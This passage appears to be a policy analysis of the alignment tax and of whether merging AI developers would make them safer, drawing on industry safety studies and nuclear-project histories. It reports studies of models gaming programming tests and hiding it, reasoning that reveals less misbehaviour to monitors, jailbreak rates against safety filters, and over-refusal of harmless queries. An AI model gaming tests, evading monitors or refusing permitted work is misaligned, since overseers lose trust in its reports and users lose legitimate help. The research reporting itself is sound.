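A developer gains from skipping alignment only if alignment costs it something, so the case for a merger depends partly on the size of the alignment tax. The earliest known use of the term is in a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*. A developer can pay the tax in four ways:

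- It spends money on extra compute and staff.
- Its model loses some capability.
- It releases the model later.
- It gives up some uses of the model, including harmless ones that look dangerous.

Researchers have measured lost capability, false refusals and the running cost of some safeguards fairly well. There is much less public information about delays and staffing.

### Lost capability

Askell and colleagues studied the alignment tax as early as 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues later found that training a model on human feedback could make it worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. The survey adds that the available remedies still left a slight loss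 in performance.

The losses looked much larger in reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, then tested it on mathematics and science. When the refusals in the training data followed a long chain of reasoning, the model's average score fell from 63% to 56%, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 60% to 31%. When the refusals were short and blunt, harmful answers almost disappeared, but the average score fell to 32%, below the 41% that the underlying model had scored before it was trained to reason.

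Better methods avoid most of this loss. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step they calculated which change to the model would improve its safety and which would improve its reasoning. If the two conflicted, they removed the part of the safety change that worked against reasoning. The table compares their results for two small models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with those of Huang and colleagues.

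| Model | Safety training | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Short refusals (Huang and colleagues) | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| s1.1-32B | Refusals with reasoning (Huang and colleagues) | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek 14B | STAR-1, an older method (Sun and colleagues) | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek 14B | SAVeR² (Sun and colleagues) | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | SAVeR² (Sun and colleagues) | 65.5 | 64.8 |

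The two teams used different sets of tests, so only the changes within each row are comparable. The small gain in the fourth row is probably noise, because one of the five tests has just 30 questions, and one more correct answer on it raises the average by 0.7 points. Sun and colleagues also trained DeepSeek's full-size R1 model (671 billion parameters), and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

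However, safety training raised the 7B model's refusal rate on harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones from 5% to 48%. Extra training on harmless questions reduced this to 22% but slightly lowered the safety score. The version in the table seems to be the one that refused 48%, since its safety scores are identical. These tests deliberately use confusing questions, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

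### Readable reasoning

A reasoning model's written steps give people, or another AI model, a chance to spot misbehaviour before the model acts. But long reasoning is expensive because developers pay for the compute to generate each token (a word or piece of a word). Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. On difficult science questions, the median length of its reasoning fell from 681 tokens to 230. The reasoning also became less useful to a monitor, and the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 44%.

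Rewarding the model for reasoning that revealed more about its eventual answer recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the length savings. The full-length reasoning uses three times as many tokens as the shortest version, but the extra tokens improve accuracy, so a developer has a commercial reason to pay for at least some of them.

In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a small model they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide it. The same kind of reward increased its share of genuine solutions from 11% to 49%. The alignment tax was negative, since a model that solves the problem is more useful than one that games the tests. But the result doesn't show that a model that hadn't been trained to cheat would improve as much.

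Ordinary training does not automatically make a model's reasoning readable. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports an experiment in which rewarding a model only for correct answers made its reasoning 2.1 points less legible than before.

### Safety filters and refusals

Many developers add filters that monitor a model's conversations and block dangerous ones. The first version of Anthropic's filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased compute use by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that drawbacks of this size "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

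The next version needs much less compute because it reuses calculations the model already makes while writing its answer. A simple check of these calculations screens every conversation, and only suspicious ones go to a filter that needs more compute. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1% to compute costs. In a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of harmless queries.

Safety filters can hinder specialists far more than the average user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of its filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general-knowledge test, but 26% of those in a much harder science test. That filter would have made the model substantially less useful to a research chemist.

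A developer whose model is better at telling hazardous requests from harmless ones can lose far fewer harmless uses while staying nearly as cautious. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's models had to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to deal with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless sequences.

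### Staff, compute and delay

The safety training in these studies used little compute by the standards of frontier AI. Huang and colleagues needed less than 15 minutes on eight chips. Sun and colleagues used 1,024 chips for their largest model, but small models needed only eight. Finding methods that work probably takes many more resources than applying them, because researchers have to test many that fail.

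Public accounts of company spending don't show how much goes to safety research. The research group Epoch AI divides Anthropic's expenses into compute for research, other compute and everything else, with no separate category for safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson gave a rough estimate of staffing, writing that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looks at the companies' publications, but a company can spend heavily on safety work that it never publishes. Gan's assumption that developers put 5% of their compute into safety research is therefore hard to check.

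Delay is also hard to measure, because developers test a model's safety and its general quality in the same weeks. As a rough idea of the time involved, testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's newer filters, which is about 42 working weeks for one person or two weeks for a team of twenty. In Gan's model, losing two weeks of lead reduces a developer's odds against a given rival by about 3%. Anthropic's six-week postponement of training in 2026 was a policy choice and doesn't show how long alignment takes.

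### Would a project without rivals pay?

Supporters of a merger expect that a project with no competitors would pay the tax. A simple example with invented numbers shows when this would make a difference:

1. An AI system is worth 100 to the developer that finishes first, and nothing to anyone else.
2. Aligning the system reduces its value by t%.
3. An aligned system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and an unaligned one has a 30% chance. A disaster leaves the developer with nothing.
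4. Two equal rivals each have a 50% chance of finishing first. If only one of them pays the tax, its chance falls by t percentage points.

With an alignment tax of t, a project without rivals can expect 0.9 × (100 − t) if it aligns its system and 70 if it doesn't. A developer whose rival skips alignment can expect 0.9 × (100 − t) × (0.5 − t/100) if it aligns its own system and 35 if it skips alignment too.

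| Tax | One of two rivals: pays alone | One of two rivals: skips | No rivals: pays | No rivals: skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43.7 | 35 | 89.1 | 70 |
| 10% | 32.4 | 35 | 81 | 70 |
| 50% | 0 | 35 | 45 | 70 |

A developer does better by adopting a safeguard with an alignment tax of 1%, whether or not it has a rival. Anthropic's newer filters seem to fit this case, and the company developed them while competing with OpenAI and Google. A merger would do little to make developers adopt safeguards with a tax this low.

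With a tax of 10%, each developer does better by skipping alignment, whether or not its rival skips it. Both therefore skip it and get 35 each, although each would get 40.5 if both did the alignment work. A merged project would do the work. In this example, a merger changes the decision when the tax is between about 9% and 22%. A binding rule that made both developers do the work would be just as effective over that range.

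The first version of Anthropic's filters may have been in this middle range, although a 24% rise in running costs is not the same as a 24% loss of value. Anthropic then made the filters cheaper. According to LessWrong's page *alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes between making developers willing to accept the tax and reducing it. If researchers can reduce a moderate tax to almost nothing, developers no longer need to merge in order to accept it. Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce the tax, because cheaper safeguards save money on every query.

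With an alignment tax of 50%, even the project without rivals would skip alignment if it considered only its own losses. Governments might choose differently. If they counted the harm to the public from a disaster as a further loss of 200, doing the alignment work would be worth 25 and skipping it would be worth 10.

Such a large tax would also give outsiders more to gain by refusing to join. Suppose the tax halves the project's speed and an outsider works at the project's untaxed speed. The outsider would close a 12-month lead in two years. If the tax slowed the project by only 10%, closing the same lead would take ten years. A large tax therefore makes a ban on outside development much more important.

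Impatient sponsors are a problem even if the ban works. Suppose alignment takes two extra years and reduces the risk of disaster from 30% to 10%, with no other drawback. Sponsors who discount later benefits by more than about 1% a month would rather skip the alignment work. At Gan's ordinary discount rate of 0.25% a month, they would accept a delay of up to eight years, but political pressure could easily push their rate above 1%.

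### The revenue a monopoly would lose

Customers of a joint project with a monopoly couldn't switch to a competitor, but they could buy less if its AI became weaker, arrived later or refused too many requests. The project would then have less money for safety research. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic expected revenue of about $4.5 billion in 2025 and losses that imply expenses of about $9.7 billion. If Anthropic spent 5% of that $9.7 billion on safety, its safety budget would be about $485 million. A 10% drop in sales would reduce its revenue by about $450 million, almost as much.

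This objection is strongest against a merger of private companies that depend on sales and investors. A monopoly could raise its prices, and governments could pay for safety work directly, as they might in MacAskill's or Belfield's designs. But taxpayers can lose patience too, and a rich monopoly may spend its money on something other than safety. There is evidence from older industries on how often companies with little competition do that.

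### Why stronger systems may cost more to align

Most of these studies measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but alignment covers more than refusals. A model could refuse every question about weapons and still alter the tests it was supposed to pass. The low cost of teaching refusals is therefore weak evidence of what it would cost to prevent that kind of deception, particularly in a system that can plan for months.

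A stronger system's work may also be harder to check. People can easily see whether a model has refused to explain how to make a poison, but they may be unable to tell whether its design for a computer chip contains a deliberate flaw. A developer might then have to spend far more on checking, or give up the uses it can't check.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning may already be getting less effective as a safeguard. *astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, quotes an OpenAI report that the reasoning of its Astra model contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Anwar and colleagues note that recent frontier models can do more without writing their reasoning down, which casts doubt on how long this kind of monitoring will work. If it fails and nothing replaces it, a cautious developer might have to go back to a less capable model. Keeping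 reasoning readable would then mean giving up the whole difference in capability between the two models, rather than generating a few hundred extra tokens.

In the extreme case, which LessWrong's page calls "Max Tax", aligning a system would make it useless, so developers would have to choose between unaligned AI and no AI at all. A joint project would then have to stop development, and its most important feature would be its power to make others stop too.

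The alignment tax could also fall. In the study of Anthropic's first filters, larger filters generally made fewer mistakes on difficult chemistry questions without letting more attacks through. More capable models might help researchers find ways to align their successors with a smaller tax. Governments would have to decide whether to merge developers before anyone knew how large the tax would be.

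## Statistical studies of competition and safety in aviation, nuclear power and other industries

A merged project might spend more on safety because it would have more money, or because it couldn't lose customers by being careful. Frontier AI is too young to test either idea statistically, but economists have tested similar ideas in older industries. They have measured how safety changed when firms became more profitable, when governments opened markets to competition, and when a local monopoly gained its first rival. Competition did no visible harm to safety in some industries and serious harm in others.

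### Airline profits and deregulation

If competition leaves companies short of money and so makes them cut corners, richer companies should have fewer accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this with 30 years of data on 35 large US airlines. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year, because an accident can itself reduce profits. She controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in safety over time. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, this would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

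This estimate has borderline statistical significance. But the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, so the link between profits and safety is probably not just a result of good managers producing both.

The link seemed strongest among the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear link among the largest. She suggests this may be because large airlines can raise money more easily or face closer inspection. Frontier AI developers resemble the large airlines in their access to money, since investors give them billions of dollars even while they make losses. A merger that merely made them richer might therefore do little for safety.

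The relationship may not be linear either. A study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% deviation from the target, up or down, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Managers who can only just reach a target may cut back on safety to do so, perhaps without realising it.

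The US government stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, which provided a more direct test of competition. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reported that accidents per million flights fell by 54% between the ten years before deregulation and the ten years after. The rate had been falling since the 1950s, and she found no significant change in the trend. Accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, though they should have become more common if airlines had neglected maintenance.

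From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was one in 870,000 on 19 new jet airlines and one in 11.8 million on established ones. The new airlines' figure comes from only three fatal accidents, so it could be due to bad luck.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept enforcing its safety rules throughout, so these statistics are reassuring about price competition under a strong regulator but can't show what would have happened without one. Deregulation also affected all US airlines at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and better aircraft may have hidden some harm.

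### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and its European competitor Airbus make almost all of the world's large airliners, so their market is an example of what can happen when only two developers remain.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. In its 2019 final report on the first crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that Boeing had let MCAS depend on a single sensor, had wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction, and had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It also found mistakes by the airline's crew and maintenance staff.

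The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated Boeing and the FAA, and its 2020 final report listed competitive pressure first among its themes. Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient airliner, in late 2010. Boeing responded in 2011 by updating the 737 as the 737 MAX instead of designing a new aircraft, and then tried hard to control costs and keep to its schedule. It also promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. This gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS, since a new system might have required such training.

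Other factors besides competition contributed to the crashes. The committee also found that Boeing had concealed information from the FAA and from airlines, and that the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, yet it let the aircraft keep flying. Airbus faced the same competition but had no comparable disaster with the A320neo.

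The case shows that close competition between two firms can push one to cut corners, though not how often this happens. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and the prospect of such losses had not made it careful enough.

Without rivals, Boeing would have had less reason to hurry the 737 MAX. But airlines could still fly Airbus aircraft when regulators grounded the plane for 20 months. If a joint AI project became the world's only supplier of frontier models, governments would find it much harder to withdraw a faulty model because everyone would depend on it.

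### Nuclear plants after the end of fixed prices

From the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent companies. A utility with regulated prices could usually recover its costs from customers, but the new owners kept the profit from every extra hour of operation. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker, 2011) puts that profit at about $120,000 an hour for a typical plant, so a 30-day shutdown would cost an owner about $86 million.

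*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in safety at reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same years at reactors they kept, which removes any trend that affected all reactors. In a summary of the work, Hausman (2014) reported improvements at the sold plants in four measures: unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. Her estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

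Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for unplanned power changes after correcting what they considered errors in data and method. The effect became much smaller and was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Together, the two analyses give good reason to think the sales did no visible harm to safety, but only weak evidence that they improved it.

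The plants also ran more. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found a 10% increase in operating performance, mostly because reactors spent less time out of service. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirmed with additional years of data that sold reactors produced more. Reactors could therefore operate for longer without a visible increase in dangerous events.

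Both sides of the argument about mergers can use this result, because plants began selling into competitive markets at the same time as ownership became more concentrated. The three largest companies came to control a third of US nuclear capacity. A company with many reactors can move experienced staff and good methods between them. Davis and Wolfram's overall estimate covers both changes, so it can't show whether the gain came from competition or consolidation.

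Hausman thinks that safety did not decline because accidents and shutdowns cost the owners money. She adds that this incentive depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that it might fail at a plant whose owner expects to close it soon. The law also limits what an owner must pay after a catastrophe, so owners have too little reason to prevent one. Her data don't show how likely a catastrophe is, because none happened at a US reactor in the years they cover.

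*Tritium on Ice*, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, shows how this gap affects decisions. Nuclear plant owners took expensive measures to make a core meltdown less likely, since a meltdown would ruin the plant. They were less willing to strengthen the containment building, which protects the public after the plant is lost. An AI developer has similar incentives. It would spend money to stop its model from deleting customers' files, but it has less reason to spend money on limiting a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway.

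### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every US nuclear plant operator is a member. INPO's inspection teams, which include staff from other operators, visit and grade each plant about every two years. The operators' chief executives learn each other's grades at a private annual meeting, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

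Operators accept this because an accident at one plant harms them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident might have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Operators also share some of the cost directly. Dubin and Rothwell (1987) explained in *Preparing for the Improbable* that the Price-Anderson Act required about $660 million of cover for an accident. Most of this would have come from a levy on every reactor, wherever the accident occurred. But the levy was then only $5 million per reactor, so fear of a public backlash was probably a much stronger motive.

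INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but this peer pressure had little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board until senior executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC's power to act if INPO failed.

US nuclear plants had far fewer unplanned shutdowns by the 1990s than in 1980. Nobody can tell how much of the drop was due to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because all operators joined it at once and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same years.

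INPO is still the best example of separate firms reducing a hazard externality without merging. But its members had little to lose by sharing what they knew, because most were local monopolies when they founded it. An AI company that tells a rival about a dangerous capability also reveals that the capability is within reach. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models this problem. A warning lets the rival take precautions but may also lead it to speed up its research. In the model, rewarding companies for reporting hazards improves safety only up to a certain level of reward, and public warnings increase the overall risk if the reward is more than twice that level.

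### Inspectors who compete for customers

Vehicle inspections are a case of competition making a service worse for society. Many governments let private garages test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the harm from a false pass falls mostly on other people.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations in New York State, which fixes the price of a test. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by less than a tenth of a percentage point, after adjusting for the cars' age, mileage and model, or about one extra pass for every hundred cars that should fail. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles were not more lenient when they had competitors nearby, which suggests that the cause was competition for customers. New stations were more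 lenient than established ones.

A much larger effect appeared in Chile, where the government decides how many vehicle inspection firms may operate in each local market. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) used 15 million inspections to study what happened when the government let in another firm. The pass rate for emissions tests rose from 90% to 95%, so stations rejected half as many polluting cars. Air pollution near these markets rose by about 20%.

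The effect was strongest where the new firm ended a monopoly. Further competitors made little difference, which would explain the small effect in New York, where most markets already had many stations. Barahona and colleagues also found some evidence that misconduct declines again once a market has enough firms.

Of the industry studies here, this one gives the most direct evidence on the effects of a merger because it measures the difference between having one firm and having two. It suggests that merging four developers into two would achieve little and that most of the benefit would come from removing the last rival. Polborn's model, in which two developers are the worst case, supports the same conclusion.

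However, Chile's government oversees the country's monopolies. Firms bid for the right to run a market, the bidding determines the price they may charge, and the government can cancel the concession of a firm that cheats. A joint AI project would need an outside authority that could replace its managers, which would be difficult if no other organisation could do the work.

Cooperation between firms can also cause harm. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, studied how BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen agreed to limit the size of the tanks holding the fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Smaller tanks left more room in the boot, but they were about 13 litres too small for the cars to meet the legal emissions limit. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that the agreement cost society between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion, after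 subtracting the benefits to the companies and their customers.

The three companies gained because breaking the rules together was less risky than breaking them alone. They would share any damage to their reputations, none of them had a reason to report the others, and a national government might hesitate to punish so much of its car industry at once. The same could be true of a joint AI project, because its member governments would be judging their own work.

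### Hospitals and banks

Research on English hospitals shows that the effects of competition depend heavily on its rules. In the 1990s, National Health Service hospitals had to compete for contracts from local health authorities and other purchasers. Prices were negotiable, and there was little public information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that hospitals with more competitors had higher death rates after heart attacks but shorter waiting times. They concluded that hospitals had sacrificed aspects of care that purchasers couldn't see to improve visible ones, such as waiting times.

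A 2006 reform in England let patients choose their hospital and fixed the price of each treatment, so hospitals could compete on quality but not on price. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared areas with many and few hospitals before and after the reform. Markets that were 10% less concentrated had about 3% fewer deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (Kessler and McClellan, 2000) found a similar pattern among elderly American heart attack patients in Medicare, which also sets prices. By 1991, their chance of dying within a year was about 1.5 percentage points higher in the least competitive areas than in the most competitive.

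Fixed prices don't guarantee this result. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021) found in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* that the 2006 reform slightly increased emergency readmissions after hip and knee replacements. New York also fixes the price of vehicle tests, and competition there made stations more lenient. When prices are fixed, firms compete on quality, which helps only if customers want the kind of quality that protects people.

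Economists have disagreed for decades about whether competition makes banks riskier. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that competition made US banks take more risk because it reduced the future profits they would lose by failing. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital. Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, countered that banks with few competitors charge higher interest on loans, which leads borrowers to take bigger risks and default more often.

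Some of the best newer evidence supports Keeley. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) uses a 19th-century rule that made it more expensive to found a US bank in a town with more than 6,000 people. Where entry was cheaper, banks lent more and the local economy grew, but the banks also took more risk and failed more often.

Keeley's reasoning implies that a joint AI project would have some reason to be cautious, because a secure monopoly would have more future income to protect. It applies less well to a catastrophe that would destroy every developer's future.

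### Why competition helps in some industries and harms others

Much of the difference depends on whether buyers can judge safety, whether the price is fixed, who bears the loss, and whether a regulator can step in.

| Case | Can buyers judge safety? | Price | Who bears the loss? | Regulator | Effect of competition on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines after 1978 | Partly | Free | Passengers and the airline | Strong | No visible harm |
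| Boeing 737 MAX | No, Boeing hid the problem | Negotiated | Passengers, then Boeing | Relied heavily on Boeing | Contributed to two crashes |
| US nuclear plants after their sale | No | Free | Owners for shutdowns, mostly the public for a catastrophe | Strong | No visible harm |
| Vehicle emissions tests | Yes, but they want leniency | Fixed | The public | Can't catch most cheating | Harmful, mainly from the first rival |
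| English hospitals in the 1990s | Barely | Negotiated | Patients | Weak on quality | Harmful |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | Fixed | Patients | Stronger | Mostly helpful |
| Banks | Barely | Mostly free | Owners, depositors and taxpayers | Varies by country | Disputed, often harmful |

Who bears the loss seems to matter most. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) distinguishes harm to a product's buyers from harm to outsiders. If buyers care about a danger and can judge it, firms can win customers by being safer and may even take more care than is worthwhile. Outsiders can't reward a careful firm this way. Chile's vehicle inspection industry illustrates the difference, since new inspection firms increased air pollution there, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in road accidents. They suggest that drivers noticed and dealt with mechanical faults even after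 a false pass, because bad brakes endanger the driver.

Even buyers who would suffer from an accident may not be able to compare how safe firms are. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it is arguably the most important quality they offer. Airlines have still remained safe under competition, so a strong regulator can probably make up for buyers' ignorance.

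The effect of competition on safety in frontier AI depends on the danger. Competition may well help prevent everyday failures, which customers notice and suffer from, as they do with airlines. A catastrophe that would mostly harm people other than the customers is closer to the case of vehicle inspections.

Another reason for concern is that AI developers set their own prices. They can compete by being cheaper, which gives them a reason to save on precautions that customers can't see, as English hospitals seem to have done in the 1990s. Regulation is also weaker in AI than in aviation or nuclear power. US officials have delayed some models, but they have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors, who work permanently at every nuclear power plant.

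On these four points, competition is more likely to increase the risk of an AI catastrophe than to reduce it. That alone doesn't show that a merger is the best remedy. Nuclear plants and airlines stayed safe while competing because a regulator could close or ground them, and a similar regulator might keep separate AI developers safe too. Only the vehicle inspection case strongly supports a monopoly, and Barahona and colleagues recommend one there because enforcement in Chile failed even though it was already intensive.

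### How far the comparison reaches

None of these industries offers as large a prize for arriving first as AI developers expect. A nuclear plant that closes for a month loses about $86 million and then returns to the same market. In Gan's model, a one-month delay permanently reduces a developer's odds of beating each rival by about 7%. Boeing's contest with Airbus was closer to a race, but if Boeing had lost, it would still have had years of orders and a chance to compete with its next aircraft. Studies of ordinary competition therefore probably understate how much rivalry could harm safety in AI. They also can't show how much of that harm a merger would prevent, because none of the firms studied stopped racing for such a prize.

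However, firms can cut corners even without a large prize at stake. Vehicle inspection stations in Chile cheated to win customers who paid a modest fee. An AI project without rivals would still have an incentive to skip precautions that protect outsiders if it earned more by doing so. Accidents in state programmes with no commercial competitors are another reason to doubt that a monopoly is enough to ensure safety.

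The studies also measure events that are common enough to count. Rose studied hundreds of accidents and Hausman many small malfunctions, and both industries learned from such events what was going wrong. Small failures of AI models may not predict a catastrophe nearly as well. A developer's models could become more reliable every year, as customers demand, while the developer remained unprepared for a failure that no earlier model could have caused.

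## Case histories of large projects that could have stopped or slowed

A joint project with a long lead could wait if its governors chose to. Several large state projects have faced a similar choice when no rival was close behind, and most carried on. But in 1974, biologists in competing laboratories stopped some of their own experiments without merging the laboratories. These histories suggest that whether a project stops or slows depends less on whether it has rivals than on what its sponsors want and whether anyone who isn't responsible for its schedule can stop it.

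### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, started work because they feared that Germany would get one first. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The project continued anyway and tested a bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

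Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, was unhappy about the work but stayed because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut to a bomb. According to his own account in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he resigned as soon as he learned, late in 1944, that the Germans had given up on building one long before. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. The authorities told Rotblat not to discuss his reasons, so his departure did little to make his colleagues question their own reasons for staying.

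The project still had reasons to continue after it lost its rival. The United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The government had also spent about $2 billion. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior adviser, warned President Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project produced nothing. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after the German surrender.

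This is good evidence that a project can keep hurrying after its original competitor disappears. It is weaker evidence about stopping for safety, because the project's leaders didn't think that finishing the bomb would endanger their own country. The people governing an AI project might be more willing to stop if they believed that the next model could kill them too.

The scientists did consider one danger to everyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a bomb could make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, setting off a reaction that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe calculated that the hot air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the project accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere. Bethe maintained that ignition was impossible. But Arthur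 Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the odds had been worse than about three in a million.

If Compton remembered correctly, the leaders had a threshold in mind and checked it before going ahead. But the people who checked it were also building the bomb, and the fullest report on the question, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated 1946, a year after the first test. Los Alamos physicists also made a serious error in 1954, when their Castle Bravo bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. An AI project would find such a check even harder, since nobody has an equation for distinguishing a safe model from a dangerous one.

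In 1952 the US government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos, partly because Teller thought Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly. The two government laboratories competed to design warheads and could check each other's work, an advantage that a joint AI project might want to copy. But they also had a common interest in continuing, and in 1978 both directors went to President Carter to argue against a ban on nuclear tests. Rival teams within a joint AI project might likewise criticise each other's models and still agree that the project should never pause.

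### The Windscale fire

The United States stopped sharing most of its nuclear research with Britain in 1946, so Britain built two reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, to make plutonium for its own bomb. According to NEI Magazine, fans cooled the reactors by blowing two tons of air a second through their graphite cores, and the pair were designed to produce 100 kg of plutonium a year. No other British organisation was competing to do this work.

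Phoebe Russell writes that the British government wanted plutonium faster than Windscale's reactors could produce it, and that tight deadlines led to corner-cutting. After the United States tested a far more powerful hydrogen bomb in 1954, British ministers wanted one too, and hoped it would persuade Washington to cooperate again. Sun explains that the bomb required tritium, which Windscale's staff began making in reactors designed only for plutonium. Ministers were also in a hurry because they expected an international ban on testing.

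Graphite stores energy when neutrons hit it, so the operators had to heat the core from time to time to release this energy safely. During one such operation in October 1957, part of a reactor caught fire. The fire burned for days and spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres. The official inquiry concluded that operators had reheated the core too soon and too quickly, with too few instruments to show them its hottest parts.

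Despite the hurry, one precaution had been kept: the filters that the physicist John Cockcroft insisted on putting at the top of the chimneys. They were so awkward and expensive to add that people called them "Cockcroft's folly", but they trapped much of the radioactive dust. A senior person with enough authority could therefore win an argument about safety inside the project, though only about an addition that didn't stop production.

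William Penney, who led the inquiry, also led the team that designed Britain's bombs. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld Penney's full report because he feared it would endanger the agreement he wanted with the United States, which Britain got in 1958. The report remained secret until 1988. The reactors stopped only because of the fire, and they never ran again.

### Challenger

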